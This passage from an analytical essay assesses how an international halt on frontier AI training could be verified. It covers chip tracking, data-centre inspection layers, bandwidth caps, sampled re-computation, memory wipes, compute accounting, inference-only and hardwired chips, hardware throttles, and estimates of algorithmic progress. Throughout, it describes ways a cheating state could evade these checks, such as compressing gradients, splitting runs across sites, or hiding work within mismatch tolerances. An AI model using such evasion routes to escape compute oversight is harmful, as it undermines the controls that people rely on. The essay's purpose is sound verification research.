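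This evidence is strong for very large sites and weak for small ones. *If Anyone Builds It* expects states to find every relevant data centre as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. But MIRI's draft would require monitoring for anything above 16 H100-equivalents, which use about as much power as sixteen homes, too little for a satellite to pick out. A cheater could also split a training run among many modest buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue of checks governments could use, imagine sites of about 5,000 chips working together, so they would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. For chips that have already left the factory, Scher and colleagues would combine the records with spying, tips from whistleblowers and challenge inspections,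 in which one state demands to see a particular building at short notice.

### Moving the chips into declared data centres

Once officials know where the chips are, gathering them in big data centres is mostly a matter of law and logistics. The largest owners already keep theirs in such centres, so the move would most affect universities, small cloud companies and firms that run their own machines. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments granted access. Barnett and colleagues agree about the inspections but give the gathering of chips a medium grade, meaning it needs significant work.

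Scher and colleagues reject relying on chip owners to volunteer, even though it would be easier politically, because some would refuse and because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They also expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first.

A less intrusive method would have each chip report its own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from within 300 kilometres of the server. The method reveals only a rough location, which a military owner might accept. But it fails if the owner extracts the key, because another device at the declared site can then reply for a chip that is somewhere else. Barnett and colleagues give such location tracking a grade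 of "low", which they use for measures that lack a working prototype or are still partly undefined.

Keeping the chips is also risky, because a government that expelled the inspectors would have all its hardware in working order and could start a forbidden training run at once. If governments scrapped both the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to step in. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips gives less warning, but they accept this so that people can keep using existing AI.

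The limit of 16 chips would also become too high as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, about five chips could do after one year what 16 can do today, and two chips could do it after two years. Soon after that, the coalition would have to monitor consumer hardware, for which Barnett and colleagues find no workable method. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

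### Checking what a data centre is doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND research institute, divides verification into two goals: checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. It describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone if governments built it fully. Together, the layers would compensate for each other's failures.

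| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | States may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | The analysis needs separate computers that both sides trust |
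| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Governments could set up the whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation. Baker and colleagues judge that the technical layers will probably be open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. The working paper deals only with runs that use thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid a run that 80 H100s can finish in a year, so a system built to the working paper's specification could miss violations of the treaty.

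Most of the technical methods rely on a difference between how machines communicate during training and during inference. When many machines train one model, each calculates adjustments to the weights from its share of the data, and they must combine those adjustments before the next step, which creates enormous traffic between them. During inference, a group of chips only receives text and sends text back.

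Inspectors could therefore limit the data that moves between groups of machines. Scher and Thiergart's example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to the outside. At the rate worked out earlier for sixteen H100s, 128 of them would generate about 256,000 tokens per second from a model with 10¹¹ weights, or roughly one megabyte per second at four bytes per token. If inspectors set the limit there, one full set of adjustments for the same model, which is 100 gigabytes at one byte per weight, would take 28 hours to send. A training run with 10,000 such exchanges would take 32 years.

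This is attractive because it needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors never see the operator's code. But the 32-year figure holds only if developers go on training as they do now. Researchers have already shown that machines can compress their adjustments about a hundredfold and exchange them less often, and the compression alone would cut 32 years to about four months. Reinforcement learning needs even less traffic, because most of the work is generating attempts, which are text. A cheater could use the declared chips to generate the attempts and a few hidden chips to update the weights. A limit on outside traffic also does not restrict training inside the group, where 128 H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over seven months. Bandwidth limits would obstruct the largest conventional training runs, but inspectors would need at least one other method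 as well.

One option is to re-run a sample of the data centre's outputs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes how this could work without revealing business secrets or customers' data. The operator declares which model it is running. Network taps record everything that enters or leaves a group of machines, but they send the foreign verifier only hashes, which are short fingerprints from which nobody can reconstruct the data. The operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own building. These computers run the declared model on the same input and compare the result with the recorded output. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that it matched.

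The taps and the sealed computers could themselves give false results or leak information, and neither country would trust electronics made by the other. Cankaya proposes that each party, and preferably a third one, bring its own machine. All the machines do the same calculation, and no result leaves the room until their answers agree. Both sides have to trust only simple parts that either can examine under a microscope, such as a glass splitter that sends the same light down two fibres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network tap based on this principle for the links between a data centre and the outside world. The tap collects evidence but does not assess it, and it does not cover the links between machines inside the data centre.

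Sampling keeps the cost down. Suppose the verifier re-runs one answer in 10,000 and the operator has faked 50,000 answers. The chance that the verifier picks none of the fakes is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.7%

A government that wants to cheat while staying in the treaty has to avoid detection every time. If the consequences of being caught are severe enough, even a modest chance of detection may deter it.

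Re-running a computation shows that the declared model produced the declared output, but not that the chips did nothing else. The match is rarely perfect, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatch, and hidden results could pass through within that tolerance. Existing prototypes leave about 1% of the output unexplained. That is probably too much, since a developer can throw away most attempts in reinforcement learning and still train well on the best ones. Slowing training substantially would require reducing the unexplained share to 0.01%, by a rough estimate, and no public prototype is known to have reached that level.

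Mismatches also create a political problem, because they can result from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will soon wreck the treaty, but if it accepts every excuse, the operator can cheat and blame the equipment. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but doesn't specify what they would be.

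Periodically clearing the machines' memory would stop an operator from building up a forbidden model there. To confirm that the memory has been cleared, the verifier fills it with random data and asks for pieces of it back. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, it must be storing the data, which leaves no room for anything else. A group of 100 H100s has about eight terabytes of fast memory. A hidden model of 100 gigabytes would take up a little over 1% of it, and 500 random checks would miss it about one time in 500. After the check, the operator reloads an approved model.

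The wipes must be frequent enough that nobody can send in a new forbidden model between them. At one megabyte per second, a small model of three gigabytes arrives in 50 minutes, so a wipe every few minutes would be safe. Current methods are much slower. Cankaya estimates that wiping the fast memory takes tens of minutes and wiping the built-in drives takes hours. In an early experiment by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping a whole rack apparently took about a day and may have left more than 100 terabytes uncleared. Moving the drives out of the racks would help a great deal. But nobody has yet shown that a timing test over the network can distinguish a server's own memory from its neighbour's, and without that a server might pass the test by fetching the right answer from its neighbour.

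The remaining method is to account for all the computation. Operators would keep a register of every job, and inspectors would check that the jobs were genuine and estimate how many chip-hours they needed. If the registered jobs account for nearly all the chip-hours in the building, too few are left for a large training run. Slowing frontier training usually requires accounting for about 95% of the chip-hours. If a government has already hidden 5% of its chips, an unexplained 5% at the declared sites would only double the computing power it can use in secret.

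Explaining 95% of a data centre's computation would still not be nearly enough for MIRI's treaty. A data centre with 10,000 H100s performs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If inspectors could explain 95% of that, about 5 × 10²³ FLOP would be left unexplained each month, and the total would pass the 10²⁴ limit within two months. To keep it below the limit for a year, they would have to explain more than 99.2%. No prototype has demonstrated even 95% against an operator trying to deceive it. The explained share depends on an estimate of how efficiently the chips could have done the declared work, and an operator who understates that efficiency can use some of the hours attributed to that work for something else.

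Power readings could provide a separate check on the register. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause together to exchange data, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this as a test of whether a facility is running the inference it declared or has replaced it with training. In one illustration, the rhythm is 0.9 cycles per second for training and 0.5 for fine-tuning, while inference has none. But the signal disappears if the building's power equipment suppresses that frequency. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that power measurements alone would hold up against a well-resourced state.

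Re-running, memory clearing or full accounting would each probably make training with present methods impractical if it reached the level given above, but only the much stricter accounting would enforce a limit as low as MIRI's. These levels depend on how developers train today. Once developers had a reason to design training around the restrictions, they might manage it in about a year, and AI systems that do research themselves could do it sooner.

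### How soon, and at what cost?

On optimistic estimates, hardware for checking how AI chips are used would take about two years to develop. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that a secure processor, added beside each AI chip in a casing that detects tampering, could probably be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for hardware that could verify agreements between states. These ranged from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to "total impossibility".

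Cankaya aims to deploy a monitoring system within weeks or months, using parts already on the market. The equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 H100s bought at $30,000 each, those limits would be $30 million and $3 million. Cankaya considers these targets politically necessary, but nobody has priced a finished system.

Many pieces are still missing. Engineers have built network taps for stock exchanges and police wiretaps, but the design also needs a filter against hidden signals, and Cankaya knows of none wired directly into simple hardware. Nobody knows exactly what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, although the cost estimate for the taps depends on it. It is also unclear how to install the taps securely and power them. Nuclear inspectors also needed electronics that both sides could trust, and after three decades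 of work they had succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya's design tries to avoid that problem by comparing machines that the two sides trust separately, which is sensible but has not been tested against a hostile state.

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded the readiness of 35 measures, rating 15 high, 12 medium and eight low. The high grades went mostly to things governments already know how to do, such as inspecting buildings, protecting whistleblowers and shutting factories. Monitoring through special hardware or software got a low grade. Chips that can run models but not train them, which would avoid the need for much of this monitoring, got a medium grade. Controls on a whole data centre got a high grade, but that category includes switching the chips off.

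*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about timing. It compares agreements between states to transfer knowledge, transfer resources, pool resources, prepare for emergencies or regulate AI. States could already verify a joint project with pooled resources, because each member sees what the others are doing. According to the report, they can't yet verify rules about computation in data centres, which a halt needs, but could after five years of serious effort. That work would include putting special verification devices in the data centres and setting up a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust.

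Scher and colleagues nevertheless believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. The disagreement is largely about secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies use the chips for their most sensitive work, and that verification must reveal none of it. MIRI's draft lets inspectors stand next to the machines, and Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. If the American and Chinese governments were frightened enough to admit each other's inspectors to nearly every data centre, a crude system might work within months, but a government that wanted to protect its military computing would have to wait for that technology.

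These assessments come from a small group of people. Aaron Scher is a co-author of MIRI's draft, the 2024 catalogue, the 35 grades and the Oxford report. Miles Brundage worked on both the RAND paper and the Oxford report. Scher, Brundage, Baker, Harack and Trager all took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief. Because of this overlap, the six publications' agreement that verification is possible but unfinished is weaker evidence than it would be from six independent groups. The people who designed the methods have also done most of the assessment. Baker and colleagues call for outside teams to attack the proposals and for companies to run pilot programmes.

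A halt could start before the verification devices are ready if governments switched off the chips they couldn't check. An inspector can confirm that the chips are off with a power meter, without putting any secrets at risk. But doctors, programmers and researchers couldn't use a data centre that was switched off, so during the first years of a halt, how much of today's AI people could still use would depend on the state of verification technology.

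## Could chips be built that run approved models but cannot train new ones?

Inspectors would have much less to check if the chips in a data centre were useless for training. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper about a "hardwired pause", a halt that relies on such chips. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones.

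Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that the pause would last "maybe 10 years". He and two of his co-authors, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the statistician William Fithian, estimated "a decade or more" in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed that Mint published in English.

### What training needs and inference does not

Training and inference both start with a forward pass, in which the chip multiplies the data by one layer of weights after another. A layer with weights W turns the input x into the output y = Wx, and each weight costs one multiplication and one addition. Inference needs nothing more. Training adds a backward pass, from the last layer to the first, to find out how the model's error depends on each weight. If g describes how the error changes with a layer's output, the chip computes two more products:

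- Wᵀg, which it passes back to the layer before
- gxᵀ, which shows how to adjust W

Training adds a backward pass to the forward pass used in inference. The backward pass computes gradients for the activations and for the weights. Each of these two computations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about six operations per weight per token, compared with about two for inference.

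Training also needs more memory than inference. The chip has to keep every layer's input until the backward pass reaches that layer. The optimiser, the algorithm that turns raw adjustments into changes to the weights, usually keeps two running averages for every weight. Together with the adjustments and a precise copy of the weights, this comes to about 16 bytes per weight, while inference can use as little as one. Training a model of 10¹¹ weights therefore takes about 1.6 terabytes, the memory of twenty H100s, before counting the stored inputs, while two H100s can run the same model. During training the chips also have to overwrite the weights at every step and exchange their adjustments, which causes the heavy traffic that bandwidth limits are meant to restrict.

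### Restricted chips and hardwired models

One design restricts the operations that training needs. This is hard because the backward pass consists of matrix multiplication, which inference chips must also do well. A designer would have to restrict other features of the chip instead. The chip might process layers only in forward order, or be unable to write its results to the memory that holds the weights. It might also have too little memory for training, or too slow a connection to other chips.

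Today's inference chips weren't built to prevent training. Scher and Thiergart warn that some could probably be repurposed for it without much effort, and cite a 2023 blog post describing how this was done with Amazon's Inferentia. Other chips may already be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in an inflexible order. Scher and Thiergart rate inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible, within one to four years, but expect people to work hard to overcome the restrictions. Chip designers are also working in the opposite direction. *Mutable Inference* (2026) describes an inference accelerator that uses idle moments in its matrix units to learn while it serves predictions.

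The restrictions on training would have to be very severe because there would be so many of these chips. If an inference-only chip trained a hundred times less efficiently than an ordinary one, ten million of them could still do as much training as 100,000 ordinary chips. To limit that to the equivalent of 1,000 ordinary chips, each inference-only chip would have to train ten thousand times less efficiently.

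The other design builds an approved model's weights into the chip so that nobody can change them. The manufacturer can fix them in read-only memory or, in one method that *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes, in the routing of the metal wires. Two H100s holding a 100-gigabyte model need about 15 milliseconds to read all its weights for each new token, although one reading can serve many users at once. A hardwired chip skips this step, which makes inference faster. But it still needs rewritable memory for the conversation so far, and *Physical Foundation Models* notes that hardwiring does not make using that memory more efficient.

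Such chips exist on a small scale. The start-up Taalas hardwired Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, into its HC1 chip. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips. *Exstill* (2026) compares the HC1 with Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, which also keeps the model on the chip but in rewritable memory. Each LPX chip holds 500 megabytes, so Google's Gemma 4 31B needs at least 64 of them. Operators can instead put a few LPX chips beside a conventional graphics chip that stores the conversation. A pause that relies on hardwired chips would have to rule out that arrangement, since the graphics chip can train models.

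Developers now replace frontier models so often that a chip built to run only one soon loses its value. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to make model-specific chips more attractive, because the approved models would stay in use for years.

### From today's chips to inference-only chips

The pause would begin at the chip factories, where a few governments can control the supply of essential machines and materials. Existing chips would have to do all the permitted inference for some time afterwards, and governments would have to register them and check that nobody used them for training. A simple legal rule could apply from the first day. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes, as one option, requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference until better measures are ready.

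Fithian concedes that the tools for checking existing chips are unfinished, but he told Nautilus that this matters less than it seems because a violation would have to be very large. By his estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas. If those were H100s, the run used at least 4–6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Stargate's newer chips are roughly two and a half times as fast, which would make the total 10²⁷ FLOP or more. He also says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

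That is a thousand times the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, which explains much of the difference in confidence about verification. The hardwired pause is meant to stop anyone from advancing the frontier, and Mint's op-ed accepts that training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect. Inspection would be easier than under MIRI's draft, but the world would have less margin of safety if someone found a way to build dangerous systems with much less computation.

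Replacing the chips would take years. A new chip normally takes a year or more to design, and a wafer then spends about three months in the factory. Hardwired models may be quicker to produce, since Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months by changing only two metal layers of a standard design. We can't infer from that how long it would take to make millions of them. If factories stopped making training-capable chips before the replacements were ready, the supply of inference available to users would stop growing.

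Once there were enough inference-only chips, governments would have to collect and destroy the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race, because waiting for them to wear out could take too long. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, partly because of heat and electrical stress and partly because newer chips make them obsolete. But a cheater who couldn't buy newer chips could still use obsolete ones, and physical failure may be slower than this. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days, a rate of about 9 faults per 100 chips a year. At that rate, even if every fault were permanent, nearly 40% of the chips would still work after ten years.

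Mint's op-ed would allow "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. These would suit a protein model such as ESM3, which takes only about 80 H100s a year to train. A preserve of a few thousand chips could serve many such projects and would still be far smaller than the fleet behind Astra.

Under this plan, the factories that make inference-only chips could return to making training chips, a risk that scrapping the factories would avoid. The first training chips would appear within months if a government still had the designs. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday therefore want strict monitoring of chip fabrication for as long as the pause lasts.

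### Where "a decade or more" comes from

The estimate depends on how much hardware a cheater would need. Eichengreen and colleagues believe that training a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that nobody could disguise their use as ordinary inference for that long. They say the duration depends on factors such as how fast training efficiency improves, but they don't give the calculation in their op-ed.

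A simple calculation of a different kind shows how sensitive any such figure is. On Fithian's estimate, Astra took roughly 40,000 chip-years. Suppose a model that is clearly more dangerous needs ten times as much computation, or 400,000 chip-years with today's methods. A hidden project has N chips, and its methods become g times as efficient each year. It succeeds after t years, when:

N × (g^t − 1) / ln g = 400,000

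| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years with 1,000 hidden chips | Years with 10,000 | Years with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 40 | 4 |
| 1.2-fold | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| 1.5-fold | 13 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 3-fold | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

With 10,000 hidden chips, the pause would last a decade only if methods improved by less than about a quarter each year. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite for recent years, the hidden project could have no more than seven chips. But threefold improvement every year for ten years would be a 59,000-fold gain, and researchers would have few chips on which to test their ideas. So "a decade or more" is plausible if the halt itself greatly slows the improvement of training methods, and much too optimistic otherwise. An accurate count of old chips matters almost as much, because 100,000 missing chips would end the pause within four years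 even if methods did not improve.

As methods improve, the training run inspectors must catch shrinks. The forum post *Is a pause enforceable* suggests that every policy of this sort may have a "breakdown point", a size below which nobody can reliably find a forbidden run. The hardwired pause should at least reach that point later than a pause that lets ordinary chip production continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China in which computing power keeps growing while both sides comply. In this model, the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier. If all new chips are inference-only and really are useless for training, computing power can grow without helping such a project much.

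Holliday told Nautilus that the ten years also depend on the United States and China both wanting to pause and each being able to verify that the other has. The United States could pause alone for some time, and Fithian thinks other countries could greatly slow a superpower that openly refused, but neither Holliday nor Fithian claims that either would last a decade.

### How training could leak through

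Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so inference-only chips could do much of the computation. If a developer generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, generation takes 20 operations per weight for every token it trains on, and training takes six. Inference-only chips could therefore do over three quarters of the computation, and a hidden project would need fewer than a quarter as many training-capable chips as it would without them.

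The two designs differ in how well they prevent this. After each update, the improved model has to produce the next attempts, so someone has to load its new weights onto the inference chips. A chip that accepts any weights would allow that. Holliday suggests letting the chips run only models that have passed safety standards, which would block the new weights unless someone broke the lock. On a hardwired chip, the original model could supply one round of attempts, and a hidden cluster could train on the best of them. But the improved model couldn't run on those chips, so the hidden cluster would have to do the later rounds alone.

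Holliday also argues that recursive self-improvement through training would not be feasible on inference-only chips, whether people or an existing model did the training. AI could still improve in ways that need no training, such as longer reasoning and better software, and the hardwired pause would provide more and faster inference for this. AI agents could also look for better training algorithms, although they couldn't test them at scale on the same chips.

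American export rules were meant to stop China from training frontier models, but for a time they allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip that has modest computing power but fast memory and is good at inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* objects that inference is becoming central to advancing AI capabilities, so a policy that focuses on pretraining misses part of what it is meant to control.

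These chips also wouldn't make an existing model safer. Barnett and colleagues point out that if someone has already trained a dangerous system, governments need to control inference, and restrictions on training matter less. If a hardwired pause started too late, chipmakers would be mass-producing the hardware for running that system.

### Who repairs the models, and who approves them?

If a hardwired model turns out to give dangerous advice or to have a hidden aim, its owner can't correct the weights without replacing the chip. Operators can handle some other faults without a new chip, by filtering the model's inputs and outputs or by connecting it to a current database so that it doesn't rely on old knowledge. Taalas also supports adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the behaviour of the fixed ones. An adapter with 1% as many weights as the main model can correct a bad habit,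 but it can also teach a new skill, so the more repairs a chip allows, the more its owner can improve the model.

A chip with replaceable, approved weights would make models easier to repair, but someone would have to train the corrected version. Some training would therefore have to be permitted during the pause, with a way to check it. Lui (2026) warns in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* against relying entirely on proving that chips do only inference. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. The scientific preserves could do the repairs if they had enough chips and all sides agreed on what counted as a repair.

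Model approval would give a few companies and officials great power. Mint's op-ed warns that frontier model developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevent it. A new company couldn't train a competing model, and its rivals' weights might be built into millions of chips. Regulation could limit prices, but governments would still have to decide which models to approve at the start, including whether American chips should run Chinese models and whether Chinese chips should run American ones.

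Chips with replaceable weights would probably check a model for a digital signature of approval before running it. A government that controlled the signing key could secretly approve a model it had trained in breach of the agreement. Requiring one signature from each side would prevent this, but either side could then block an urgent safety repair.

### Licences and throttles

Governments could also put controls into chips that remain able to train. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these in a "Compute Pause Button". A FLOP cap limits how many operations the hardware may perform. Offline licensing stops a chip unless its owner keeps entering new licences, which a regulator can issue without connecting to the chip. A licence for 10²¹ FLOP would keep an H100 busy for about a month. Model locking restricts which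 models a chip may run, and a fixed set restricts which other chips it may work with.

A FLOP cap alone cannot allow inference while blocking training, because both use up the same allowance. The regulator would also have to add model locking or fixed sets, which would create something close to an inference-only chip that somebody could unlock.

That makes a mistake easier to reverse, but it also gives a cheater something to attack. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add chip registries, export controls and production limits to the hardware controls. They compare the three parts of their plan (technical, traceability and regulatory) to the legs of a tripod. They also suggest lowering the legal threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before, which would partly compensate for better algorithms. They admit that some of the mechanisms, particularly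 those that modify hardware, are not ready to deploy.

A throttle slows a chip down without switching it off. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated one on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. They restricted memory resources such as the size and speed of the cache (a small, fast memory close to the processing units). Cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. Performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. The circuits would add fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, a negligible number for such a chip.

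In the simulations, shrinking the cache made chips up to 80% slower at reading a long prompt but hardly affected how fast they generated an answer. Making the cache slower mainly affected answer generation. The simulations covered inference, but training resembles prompt reading because the chip processes many tokens at once. A smaller cache might therefore slow training while leaving answer generation mostly unaffected, although users with long documents would wait longer.

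Ma and Forzani designed the throttle for a different emergency, in which an AI system misbehaves and its operators need time to investigate. They assume that a trusted authority can trigger it and that nobody can alter the chip's circuits. Under a treaty, the chip's owner might be a government with its own chip laboratories and a strong motive to alter them. Even a perfect throttle would only slow training fivefold, and with training methods improving threefold each year, a cheater would make up for the slowdown in about a year and a half.

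## Could research into better algorithms be restrained?

Any of these controls would last longer if training methods improved more slowly. A compute threshold limits the number of operations in a training run, but better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that limits on computing power would probably stop working altogether if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

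### How fast do training methods improve?

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by how much less computation is needed each year to reach the same capability. The main estimates range from about 3 times less to 60 times less per year, partly because they measure different things.

The threefold figure in MIRI's draft comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI. It starts from a scaling law for a model's error in predicting text:

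L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that each weight and token counts for more each year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they estimated the yearly increase from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly gain of 2- to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two similar figures, Amodei's guess of about 4 and an estimate of 3 based on the falling cost of running models.

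The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. It also assumes all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author helped write the 2024 paper, reports a criticism that this assumption may have made growth look up to nine times faster than it was.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, C, and assumed that

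C = k log F + b

where F is the training computation, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Among leading models Δb was 0.297, and k averaged 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6. But k comes from only twelve models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The second generation alone would give a factor of 4 and the most recent a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

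*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025) gives the highest estimate. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least computation so far and fitted a line through them. Between 2023 and 2025, the median gain was 16-fold a year, and a mean using his own subjective weights was close to 60-fold. Both figures are for catching up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because latecomers know the capability is possible and can use distillation.

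Scher's estimates for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought this spread suggested the method is unreliable, but agreed that threefold is too low an estimate of catch-up progress. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's author guesses 10-fold, with an interval of 2 to 50, and says his answer might change from day to day.

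### How soon would a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP wear out?

Suppose a run capped at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP has to match a model that once took 5 × 10²⁶, about the lower estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Methods must become 500 times as efficient. If they improve g-fold each year, this takes

t = ln 500 / ln g

years. The last two columns of the table show what happens if a halt slows progress, so that an improvement that used to take one year takes two or ten.

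| Yearly gain before the halt | Years at the old pace | Years at half the pace | Years at a tenth of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 11 | 57 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 6.9 | 35 |
| 16-fold | 2.2 | 4.5 | 22 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 3.0 | 15 |

The higher rates deserve some weight in estimating how soon a capped run could match Astra, because Astra already exists and the run would be catching up. The lower rates are a better guide to how soon a capped run could surpass Astra, since there would be no stronger model to learn from.

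Governments could lower the limit as methods improve. It would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years if efficiency tripled each year, or in just over one year if efficiency grew 60-fold each year. Each cut would also ban more of the narrow scientific models that most supporters of a halt want to keep.

A steady decline in the computation needed would at least give governments time to react. But the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it 7.2-fold by itself, according to a figure that Scher and colleagues cite. That is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need so little computation that they would fall below any threshold.

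### Would a halt slow the progress down?

It probably would, because all these rates come from years of rapid growth. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, and the number of people working at AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared. A halt would end the growth in computation and probably the growth in staff.

Some of the measured progress may also have come from using old ideas at a larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer replacing an older design, the LSTM. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. In an example that Epoch AI's author reproduces, it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor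 of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If training runs could no longer grow, that source of progress would end. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit, so applying their results to runs near the limit is a long extrapolation. Models also improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which Epoch AI's author attributes mainly to better data, and a compute threshold doesn't stop people from improving their data.

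A legal ban on research would slow progress further. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, even a fall to 10% would put the world in the last column of the table. Progress might fall by less, because many researchers now duplicate one another's work, and those who carried on illegally might be unusually determined.

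Algorithm researchers wouldn't need much hardware to begin with. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to improve on the most advanced models would eventually need a bigger cluster, which would be easier to detect.

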